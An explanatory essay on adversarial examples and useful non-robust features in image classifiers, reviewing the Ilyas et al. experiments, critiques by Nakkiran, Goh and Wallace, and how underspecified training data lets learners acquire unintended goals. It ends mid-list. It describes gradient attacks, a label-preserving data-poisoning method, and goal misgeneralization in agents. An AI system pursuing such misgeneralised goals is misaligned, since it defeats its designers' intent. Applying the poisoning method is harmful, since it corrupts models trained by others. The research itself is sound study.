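# Predictive features humans cannot see, and the goals a learner can acquire from them

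## Features, adversarial examples and goals that training data cannot tell apart

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes. An image classifier, for instance, takes in a picture and outputs a label such as "cat". Its developers start with a neural network, a formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They run labelled pictures through it and adjust the weights until it labels most of them correctly. The developers choose the pictures and labels, but not which patterns in the pictures the network comes to depend on, some of which no person perceives. Experiments from 2019 onward showed that many of these imperceptible patterns predict the right label on ordinary pictures, much as whiskers or ears do.

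Developers also train systems that act, for example by playing games, carrying out tasks or answering requests. They hope these systems will pursue the goals the developers intended. If the training data contain predictive patterns that the developers cannot perceive, a system can perform well in training while pursuing a goal that the developers would never think to rule out. Researchers disagree about how often real systems acquire such goals and how much it would matter if they did.

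### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong while people see no relevant difference. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted the numbers that make up the image up or down by 0.007, which is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

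The direction of each shift came from the network itself. Training relies on a loss, written L(θ, x, y), which is large when a model with weights θ gives a wrong answer on image x with correct label y. To train the model, a program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (how much the loss would change if each weight rose a little) and moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker holds the weights still, computes the gradient with respect to the image, and moves the image so that the loss rises. In the panda case this took a single step:

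x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ε is the size of the shift, and the sign of the gradient says whether each number goes up or down.

Shifts this small have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of n numbers, with weights of average size m. Moving each number by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the output by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so shifts of 0.007 raise the output by about 1,054 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel.

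A real network is more complicated than a weighted sum, and its gradient changes as the image moves, so one big step is a crude attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of their work:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) )

The step size is α. If a step carries the image outside the set of allowed images, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest allowed one. A common choice for that set is every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. The attack increases the loss, so "descent" here means descent on the negative of the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images, and the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that an attacker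 who uses only gradients will not do much better.

Newer systems have the same weakness. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog. Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that an example made for one model often fools another with a different design and different training pictures. This suggests that separately trained models depend on some of the same features, since transfer would be hard to explain if each model's flaws were unique to it.

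### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Adding up small shifts explains how a faint change can have a large effect, but not why the weights line up with faint patterns. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the models had failed to learn the concepts behind the labels, and likened them to a Potemkin village that looks sound only on natural data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that the faint patterns carry real information about the label, so training for accuracy favours using them.

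Their definitions cover a task with two classes, which they write as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number: how furry the image is, say, or how strong some faint pixel pattern is. They scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful, to degree ρ, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over images and their labels. In words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A feature is robust, to degree γ, if it stays useful when an adversary may add to each image the worst change δ from an allowed set Δ(x):

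E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, and fails to keep even a zero correlation under the second.

A feature that is always +1 or −1 and matches the label on 90% of images has a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the adversary can reverse it on any image, then in the worst case it mismatches the label every time and its usefulness falls to −1. If the adversary can reverse it on only a tenth of the images, all of which it had matched, its usefulness falls to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the feature is robust.

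People affect the two conditions through Δ, because they decide which changes should make no difference, but neither condition refers to human eyesight. A feature can therefore be non-robust and visible, or robust and overlooked, although the faint patterns behind the panda case are both non-robust and invisible.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions also classify some features as useful and non-robust when their non-robust part carries no information about the label. For example, a useful robust feature can be added to a faint pattern unrelated to the label. The sum still correlates with the label because of the robust part, but an adversary can reverse it by changing the faint part. The case that faint patterns can be informative therefore rests more on the experiments than on the definitions. Ilyas and colleagues argue that their experiments rule out the possibility that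 all useful non-robust features are of this kind, because networks trained on images whose labels all looked wrong to people went on to classify ordinary photographs well above chance.

### What the two kinds of training reward

Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted sum of features plus a constant b. The classifier outputs the sign of b + Σ w_f · f(x), where w_f is the weight on feature f. Standard training minimises the average loss on the data as they are, E[L(θ, x, y)]. With the simplest loss, that quantity is

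−E[ y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x)) ] = −b · E[y] − Σ w_f · E[ y · f(x) ]

Each feature affects the training loss only through its usefulness, E[y · f(x)]. If furriness and a faint pixel pattern both have a usefulness of 0.3, a unit of weight on either one lowers the loss by the same amount. Standard training has no term that could favour the feature people can see.

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst allowed change to each image:

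E[ max over δ in Δ(x) of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For a classifier with a single feature and a positive weight w, the part of this loss that depends on w is −w times the worst-case average in the definition of robustness. That average is negative for a non-robust feature, so putting weight on the feature now raises the loss. In practice, developers run PGD to find damaging changes to a batch of training images, adjust the classifier's weights using the altered images, and repeat.

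Adversarial training makes networks more robust to attack but less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 46% of test images correctly under their strongest attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images, where the best standard model reaches 99.5%. Part of that last difference comes from the design of the networks. Across the 98 robust models compared under the same limit on the attacker, accuracy on unaltered images averages 12.01 points below the best standard model, but only 7.59 points below standard models of the same or a similar design. If adversarial training makes a network give up informative features, its accuracy should fall. But the loss of accuracy alone is weak evidence for this,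 because robust classification is also harder to learn. Mądry and colleagues found that it takes a considerably larger network.

### Counting the rules that fit

A learner that can use patterns people cannot see has more ways to fit its training data. Its consistent set contains all the criteria that it can represent and that fit the data equally well. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) used this idea in a procedure that keeps every rule compatible with the examples so far and removes those that a new example contradicts. The remaining rules are still usually called the "version space".

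Suppose a learner must answer yes to pictures of cats and can use two yes/no features: a cat shape, which people can see, and a faint pixel pattern, which they cannot. In the training data, every cat picture has both features and every other picture has neither. Four rules based on these features give the right answer on all the training data, and they differ only on pictures with just one of the features, which never appear in training.

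| Rule | Both present | Shape only | Pattern only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | yes | yes | no | no |
| Follow the pattern | yes | no | yes | no |
| Require both | yes | no | no | no |
| Accept either | yes | yes | yes | no |

A rule over k yes/no features assigns yes or no to each of their 2^k combinations. If all k features agree throughout training, only two combinations occur (all present and all absent), and the data determine the answer for those two. Each of the other 2^k − 2 combinations can be assigned either answer, so 2^(2^k − 2) rules fit the data.

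| Features (k) | Combinations | Combinations absent from training | Rules that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 16,384 |

A fifth feature takes the number past a billion.

If there are four such features but the designer perceives only the cat shape, the designer will think that k is 1, that exactly one rule fits, and that the training data have fixed what the system will respond to. In fact, 16,383 other rules fit just as well. A million more pictures of the same kind would rule out none of them, because each picture would again show either all the features or none.

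Vidal points out in *Unbiased Learner* that when a learner can represent every possible rule, exactly half of the surviving rules classify any unseen case as a yes and half as a no. Each labelled picture with a new mixed combination would therefore halve the set, and fourteen of them, one for each missing combination, would leave a single rule. But the designer cannot ask for those fourteen, because a photograph with the cat shape and without the faint pattern looks like any other photograph of a cat.

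Counting only the rules that a particular learner can represent shrinks the set, but many rules can remain. A classifier that compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold can represent all four rules for k = 2 and 33 of the 64 for k = 3. A more serious limit is that the count does not show how likely a learner is to acquire each rule, and the rules are not all equally likely. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) attributes the outcome to the learner's inductive biases (its built-in leanings toward some solutions over others) and to chance, such as the random starting weights. If the learner leaned strongly enough toward visible shapes, the other 16,383 rules for k = 4 would be harmless.

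### Imperfect correlation and mixed rules

Features in real data rarely agree perfectly. Suppose half the training pictures are cats, and the shape matches the label on 95% of pictures and the pattern on 93%, with independent errors. The two features then disagree on about 11% of pictures, so every combination of them appears in training, and no rule based on them fits without error. A rule that follows the shape is wrong on 5% of pictures, and one that follows the pattern is wrong on 7%. A rule that calls a picture a cat only when both features indicate a cat is wrong on 6%, as is a rule that needs only one of them. The shape rule fits slightly better than the others, and whether the others still "fit" depends on how much extra error one tolerates.

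The consistent set therefore needs a tolerance. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a tolerance, ε, to define the Rashomon set as all the models whose loss is within ε of the best available. This typically corresponds to a drop in accuracy of 1 to 3%. These models can be about equally accurate while relying on different features. A tolerance of one percentage point admits three of the four rules in the cat example, and a tolerance of two points admits all four.

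Suppose instead that the pattern errs on only 3% of pictures and the shape on 5%. A tolerance of one percentage point then excludes the rule the designer wanted. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, in which the most accurate predictor on the training data has to use a cue that will not hold up later. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. They contrast this with underspecification, where the data cannot distinguish the intended rule from its rivals. Networks that differed only in their random seed reached the same accuracy on ordinary test data but behaved differently on tests designed to probe them. The worked count is an example of underspecification. A predictive pattern that people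 cannot see can cause either problem, and collecting more data of the same kind will not fix either one.

Standard training puts weight on any useful feature, so learners also tend to mix features instead of settling on one. For example, a classifier might put weight 0.6 on the shape and 0.4 on the pattern, where each feature is normally +1 or −1. Shown a cat without the pattern, it computes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and answers yes. If an attacker pushes the pattern down to −2, the sum becomes 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and it answers no. It would be wrong to describe this classifier as following only the shape or only the pattern, because its answer depends on both. Realistic consistent sets contain many such blends, and many of these behave as intended until one feature takes an unusual value.

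### From a learned criterion to a goal

A trained system's learned criterion is what its outputs actually track. For the blended classifier, that is the weighted sum of shape and pattern. The classifier receives pictures and returns labels, and does nothing to make cats or the pattern more common in the world. A learned criterion becomes a goal only in a system that acts to bring about whatever the criterion picks out, such as a robot that moves around until its camera shows something that scores high on the criterion.

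Researchers define goals by behaviour, without making claims about inner experience. Shah and colleagues call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing some task well. They don't require the model to represent the goal internally or desire it. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues compare two explanations of a system's behaviour, one that treats it as an agent pursuing some reward and one that treats it as a device following a fixed routine with no aim. If the agent explanation makes the observed behaviour more probable, but the system earns little of the reward its designers intended, they call the result goal misgeneralization. They found it in game-playing agents that stayed competent in new levels but pursued the wrong goal.

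The wording of Shah and colleagues is broad enough to cover a classifier whose task is labelling. But there is a good reason to keep the word "goal" for systems that act, because showing that a system has a goal takes different evidence from showing that a classifier's outputs track a pattern humans cannot see. For the classifier, it is enough to vary the pattern and check whether the labels change. To show that a system has the pattern as a goal, one has to see it act competently to reach the pattern at the expense of what its designers wanted. An acting system also has some control over what it encounters, so it can arrive at combinations of features that its training data lacked, whereas a classifier meets them only if someone supplies them.

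Langosco and colleagues chose to study agents partly because it is hard to tell whether a classifier failed because it lacked ability or because it learned the wrong goal, and they cite adversarial examples to illustrate this. GoogLeNet's "gibbon" label might be an error of perception, or it might be the correct output of a rule that worked on every ordinary photograph, applied to a picture in which someone had reversed the features the rule depends on.

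## Training on images that look mislabelled

A small alteration that makes GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon may reverse patterns that really do distinguish the two animals, or it may exploit a quirk of that network. To distinguish between these possibilities, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on altered photographs whose labels looked wrong to people, then tested it on ordinary photographs. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the old network, the new one would have learned nothing useful about real photographs.

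The experiment has five steps:

1. Train a standard classifier, C, on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.
2. Take one of those photographs, for example of a dog, and choose a target class, for example "cat".
3. Use PGD to change the photograph slightly until C labels it "cat". People still see a dog.
4. Put the changed photograph into a new training set with the label "cat".
5. After doing this to every training photograph, train a new network from scratch on the new set alone, and test it on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

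The attack in step 3 lowers the loss for the target class t instead of raising the loss for the correct class:

x_adv = the x′ that minimises L_C(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here L_C is the loss of classifier C, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the numbers in the image. Each number ranges from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, the limit ε on this distance was 0.5. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so a change of that size, spread evenly, shifts each number by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

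### Random and fixed targets

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class in two ways. In the random-target version, they drew it at random for each photograph. Pictures of dogs then carry every label about equally often, so the visible dog barely helps predict the label, but the faint pattern that PGD added does predict it.

In the fixed-target version, every photograph's target is the class listed after its own. In CIFAR-10, cats are labelled "deer", deer are labelled "dog" and dogs are labelled "frog". The visible animal perfectly predicts the training label, but that label is always wrong, so a network that learned from visible shapes would classify an unaltered dog as a frog. A network that classifies it as a dog must have learned the faint dog pattern from altered pictures of deer, because those are the only training pictures labelled "dog".

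Ilyas and colleagues ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad animal classes. The table gives accuracy on unmodified test photographs.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

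Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, a network that always answered "dog" could score about 58%, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories used, but neither altered training set could have taught a network to do that. Random targets make all nine labels equally common, and fixed targets give the large share that belonged to "dog" to another label.

The networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs that other researchers had collected to check whether years of work on the original test set had inflated scores on it. The random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-target network scored 44%.

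### Which rule the network learned

The fixed-target data are a real example of a training set that fits two different rules. A network could recognise the visible object and output the next class in the list, or recognise the faint pattern and output the class that pattern belongs to. Both rules give the same output on the altered pictures but different outputs on untouched ones, so testing a network on untouched pictures shows which rule it relies on more.

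On CIFAR-10, the network gave the true label 43.7% of the time, as the pattern rule would, and the next label 16.2% of the time, as the shape rule would. It gave other labels the remaining 40% of the time. So it relied more on the faint patterns, even though the visible shapes predicted the training labels perfectly.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues altered the pictures using an adversarially trained network instead of C. Small changes rarely alter that network's output, so the pictures gain little of the target's faint pattern. A new network trained on these pictures therefore learned the shape rule, giving the next label 65.5% of the time and the true label only 5.8%.

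The preference for faint patterns depends on the details of the attack. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10 with two other limits on how much the images could be changed.

| How the training pictures were altered | True label | Next label |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, L2 distance up to 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran, L2 distance up to 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
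| Nakkiran, each number changed by up to 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, L2 distance up to 0.5, adversarially trained C | 5.8% | 65.5% |

In the third row, the network followed visible shapes more often than faint patterns, but it still gave the true label far more often than a network following only shapes would have. These results are good evidence that networks can learn faint patterns that carry over to real photographs, but weaker evidence that networks prefer such patterns to visible ones.

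Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh, then both at OpenAI, were sceptical at first but each replicated it with their own code. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, replicated both versions on CIFAR-10. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the random-target version to five sets of medical images.

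Nakkiran also points out that the fixed-target result implies a way to corrupt training data without changing the labels. Suppose an attacker alters every picture of a bird slightly towards "cat" but keeps the correct label, "bird". The faint cat pattern now goes with the label "bird", so a network trained on these pictures will tend to call unaltered cats birds. If the attacker treats every class this way, the CIFAR-10 result implies that the network should give the attacker's intended wrong label 43.7% of the time. A person checking the training set would see nothing wrong, because every picture would match its label.

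### Visible cues that leak into the changes

Some of the new network's accuracy in the random-target experiment may come from features people can see rather than from non-robust ones. An attack that pushes a picture towards "cat" may, for example, make its shape slightly more cat-like, and the new network could learn from that.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the experimenters' published reply, gives a simple example. Suppose a feature f is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by only 0.1. The feature is robust, because no allowed change comes close to reversing it. Relabelling the pictures at random brings its correlation with the label to zero. The attack then raises f by 0.1 in every picture labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "dog", which brings the correlation up to 0.1. A classifier that computes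 a weighted sum of features would put a positive weight on f, and would then label every ordinary picture of a cat or dog correctly without using any non-robust feature.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of this happens on CIFAR-10. Goh took ten robust features, one for each class, from an adversarially trained linear classifier, then trained a new linear classifier on the random-target pictures using only those features. The new classifier labelled 23.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly. Chance is 10%, so some visible information had leaked in. The true amount could be larger, since a deep network might extract more from robust features than a linear classifier can.

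Goh presents leakage as 23.5 points out of 88%, but 88% matches the Restricted ImageNet result. Goh used CIFAR-10, where the random-target result is 63.3%, so leakage could explain a larger share of that result than Goh's comparison suggests.

The same test on the fixed-target pictures gave 6.81%, which is below chance, as expected if the visible cues point to the wrong class. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-target accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues reply that leakage was one of the main reasons they created the fixed-target version. Robust features still point to the original class after a small change, so using them lowers the network's score on ordinary photographs. The fixed-target scores are therefore the better evidence. They probably understate how much a network can learn from the faint patterns, because it also learns a misleading rule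 from the visible shapes.

### Is the new network just copying the old one?

Another objection is that the new network learns from the old network instead of from anything in the photographs. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even on unaltered photographs. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, so that it labelled about 63% of photographs correctly, and ran it on the 50,000 training photographs. Wallace then trained a new network on only the 18,768 photographs that the first network had got wrong, using its wrong labels. The new network was trained on no correct labels, yet it labelled 49.7% of test photographs correctly.

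In a second test, Wallace trained a network to read handwritten digits, which it did with 99.1% accuracy, and then had it label pictures of clothing as if they were digits. It might label a dress as an 8, for example. A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these meaningless labels read 91.04% of real handwritten digits correctly.

Wallace describes both results, and those of Ilyas and colleagues, as forms of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another by training on its outputs. On this account, the wrong labels carry information about the old network, and the new network uses that information to partly reconstruct the old one.

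Engstrom and colleagues agree that features pass from one network to the other, but say that this is the same as their own hypothesis. The new network cannot be copying the old one's weights, because the experiment also works when the two have different designs. And if the old network's outputs had depended only on quirks, a network that imitated them would do badly on real photographs. They explain Wallace's CIFAR-10 result in the same way. A half-trained network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that mistake will also associate green with frogs, and will often be right, because many photographs of frogs have green backgrounds.

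The reply is convincing about whether the features are real, since both teams measured accuracy on unmodified test data with correct labels. But Wallace's results show that learning from wrong labels isn't enough to establish that the features are invisible, because a network can also learn from visible ones, such as a green background. The fixed-target experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because its labels depend only on the true classes, so they contain no information about how the old network responds to each picture. Anything the new network learned from the old one had to come through pixel changes too small for people to notice.

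Examples of a network's outputs are not enough on their own to let a new network reconstruct it. Nakkiran built altered pictures that fool the old network just as reliably, but a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about ordinary photographs. Engstrom and colleagues use this result to answer the remaining version of the objection, that enough examples might work whatever features they contained.

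### What a faint but useful feature could look like

The experiments show that the networks use faint patterns without showing what the patterns are. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for examples in linear features, which are weighted sums of the numbers in the image and are simple enough to analyse exactly. If a is the list of weights and s is the standard deviation of a·x over the data, the scaled feature is f(x) = a·x / s, with the average image subtracted beforehand. An attacker who can move the image by a distance ε does the most damage by moving it directly along a or directly against it, depending on the label. That changes a·x by ε‖a‖, so

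usefulness under attack = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖ / s

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness, and the second is the loss from the attack. The loss is large when s is small, that is, when ordinary images vary little along a. In that case a small push can move an image further than the natural difference between classes would.

Goh applied this to telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, dividing the variation among the pictures into uncorrelated directions that ranged from broad patches of light and dark to fine detail. The fine-detail directions were less robust than the broad ones but less useful, and no single direction was both useful and clearly non-robust.

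Goh then added many of the non-robust directions together, with each one's sign chosen to agree with the label. The sum was useful but still non-robust. For example, suppose there are 100 uncorrelated fine patterns, each with a usefulness of only 0.05. Their sum has a variance of 100, so dividing it by 10 brings the variance back to 1 and gives a usefulness of 100 × 0.05 / 10 = 0.5. If each direction has length 1, s is 0.25 and ε is 0.5, an attack can lower the correlation with the label by 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, both for any one pattern and for the scaled sum. The combined feature is ten times as useful as each of its parts, but an attacker can still drive its correlation with the label down to 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. A person looking for a single telltale mark would not find one, because the information is spread over many fine patterns.

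Goh's other construction combines a robust, useful feature with a faint, useless one, a mixture that the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues accidentally include. Such mixtures cannot explain the result of the fixed-target experiment. Attacking one reverses only the useless part and leaves the robust part in place under a wrong label. A network trained on those images would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label and would fail on ordinary photographs. Goh found it surprising that the experiment could separate the two kinds of feature when no concise definition yet does.

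### Rebuilding photographs from a network's internal features

If vulnerability to attack comes from faint patterns in the data, removing them should let standard training produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the CIFAR-10 training photographs to contain mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses.

They treated the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, written g(x), as its features, since the last layer only takes weighted sums of them. To rebuild a photograph x, such as one of a frog, they started from another training photograph picked at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to make

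‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖

as small as possible, where x_r is the rebuilt image. They then gave x_r the label of x, "frog". The random starting point matters because any feature the network ignores should keep roughly its starting value, which has nothing to do with frogs. Unlike in the relabelling experiment, the pixels could change by any amount.

For comparison, the researchers rebuilt the photographs from the features of a standard network. Each rebuilt image tended to look like the random photograph it started from, so most of them appeared mislabelled. The table shows how well networks trained on each set classified the original CIFAR-10 test photographs, with and without an attack.

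| Training data | Training method | No attack | L2 limit 0.25 | L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original photographs | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from a standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the standard way, without adversarial examples, on images rebuilt from a robust network had considerable resistance to attack. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, reduced its accuracy by no more than another two percentage points. A network trained on images rebuilt from a standard network reached 87.68% accuracy on ordinary photographs but had almost no resistance. Both results held when the new network had a different design from the one that supplied the features, so the images did not simply encode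 one network's weights.

Engstrom and colleagues take this as a counterexample to any claim that a particular ingredient of standard training always makes networks vulnerable, since the training used all the usual ingredients and the network was still fairly robust. But it was less robust than an adversarially trained network, scoring about 48% at a limit of 0.25, compared with 82.48%. Part of the gap comes from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary pictures, since a network of this kind scored 62.49% under the same attack on unseen photographs rebuilt in the same way.

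Crawford and colleagues found a much larger gap under a stronger attack, which could change every number in the image by up to 8/255. That allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74, more than three times the largest limit in the table. Networks trained on the rebuilt images scored 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training. They also tested whether attacks on such a network change the outputs of separately trained copies, which should happen if the attacks alter features of the data rather than exploit one network's quirks. They concluded that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features. Rebuilding a training set therefore weakens the faint patterns without removing them, and a developer who could see only the pictures could not tell how much was left.

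### Why the same attack fools different networks

Shared non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer, and Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They made a fixed-target training set by attacking a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and trained a network of each design on that set. They also measured how often attacks made for the ResNet-50 fooled networks of each design given standard training on ordinary photographs. The designs that learned more from the altered pictures were also fooled more often by transferred attacks. The pattern held when they counted only attacks that made the other network give the label the attacker had aimed for.

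Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, notes that the comparison measures how well each design picks up the non-robust features that a ResNet-50 uses, not non-robust features in general. VGG, an older design, was far behind the others. It may depend on different faint patterns or on fewer of them, but the comparison cannot show which. Five designs are also a small sample, and networks that resemble a ResNet-50 might do well on both measures for other reasons. Nakkiran's altered pictures provide some independent support for the link between the two measures, because they don't fool other networks, and networks trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary images. Engstrom and colleagues found that these pictures fall on the same trend line.

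If shared features are the cause, training a second network does little to expose a faint pattern that the first depends on, because both may use the pattern and so agree on almost every picture.

### What Ilyas and colleagues do not claim

Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples come from flaws such as overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its training pictures. They claim that fixing such flaws would not eliminate adversarial examples, because a flawless network trained only for accuracy could still gain accuracy by using non-robust features. Many readers took the title of their paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, to mean that every adversarial example comes from useful features, a reading they reject.

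The paper also does not claim that the data alone are responsible. A set of photographs can contain a faint but useful pattern that some network designs can learn and others cannot.

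## Which adversarial perturbations carry real features

Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary attacks often alter patterns that predict the label in real photographs, but they accept that some attacks only exploit a flaw in one network. The difference matters for learned goals because any network trained on the same photographs could learn a predictive pattern, while there is no particular reason to expect it to share another network's flaw.

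### Attacks that fool only one network

Nakkiran designed an attack that leaves predictive patterns alone. When ordinary PGD pushes a picture of a dog towards "plane", part of each step may add things that really do go with planes, such as the blue of the sky. The rest of the step exploits accidents of the network's weights. To isolate the accidents, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights, and made the attack minimise

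L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

Here f is the network under attack, t is the target class ("plane"), y is the correct class ("dog") and f_i is one of the ten other networks. The sum is small when f classifies the picture as "plane" and the other ten still classify it as "dog". Making the picture bluer would push all eleven networks towards "plane", so the attack has to find a change that pushes f towards "plane" but not the other ten.

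The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show results from repeating the fixed-target experiment, in which a new network learns from altered pictures labelled with the next class in the list.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Retrained: true label | Retrained: next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, each number changed by up to 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
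| Nakkiran's attack, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 distance up to 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network in the third column was not one of the ten, so the attack had avoided what separately trained networks have in common, not just the quirks of those ten. The retrained network scored 2.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing, because it learned the visible shapes and so gave the next label instead of the correct one. Crawford and colleagues repeated the fixed-target test and got 7.8% with Nakkiran's attack, compared with 33.4% with ordinary PGD.

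At these limits, nearly every picture has a flaw of this kind close by. PGD finds mostly predictive patterns because the gradient leads to them, and a different search finds flaws. Ilyas and colleagues reply that if PGD merely leaked a little of the target class into each picture, a retrained network should rely mainly on the visible shapes, but in their own fixed-target test it did not. That result holds at their L2 limit of 0.5, but in the first row of the table the network relied mainly on the shapes.

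### Black squares and white squares

Nakkiran also built a dataset whose only useful pattern is robust. Each picture is all black (every pixel −1) or all white (every pixel +1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The sign of the pixels' sum gives the correct colour even if an attacker changes every pixel by almost 0.9.

Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test picture. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data. To fit a black square labelled "white", a network must give the opposite answer for other black squares that differ from it only in faint noise. Its output must therefore change steeply over tiny distances, which an attacker can exploit.

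However, even this dataset has non-robust features under the definition that Ilyas and colleagues use. Let f be +1 when the pixels add up to more than zero and −1 otherwise. Let f′ equal f when all the pixels lie within 0.1 of pure black or all lie within 0.1 of pure white, and equal −f otherwise. Every picture in the dataset meets that condition, so f and f′ are equally useful. But an attacker who can change a pixel by 0.21 can always move it out of that range and flip the sign of f′.

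The same trick works for any robust feature. Nakkiran therefore calls the definition vacuous, since every dataset has non-robust features if one allows strange enough classifiers. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it does little to undermine the experiments, because an ordinary network is unlikely to learn anything like f′, while networks of several designs did learn faint patterns from photographs. The objection does show that the claim "the data contain a non-robust feature" is incomplete until someone specifies which learners could find it.

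### Faint features under other training methods

The networks in the relabelling experiments differed in design, but they all learned from labelled pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features also help networks that learn in other ways. They compared training on labels with three methods that do without them:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to two altered copies of the same photograph.
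- Masked image modelling hides patches of a photograph and trains a network to fill them in.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise that the developers have added.

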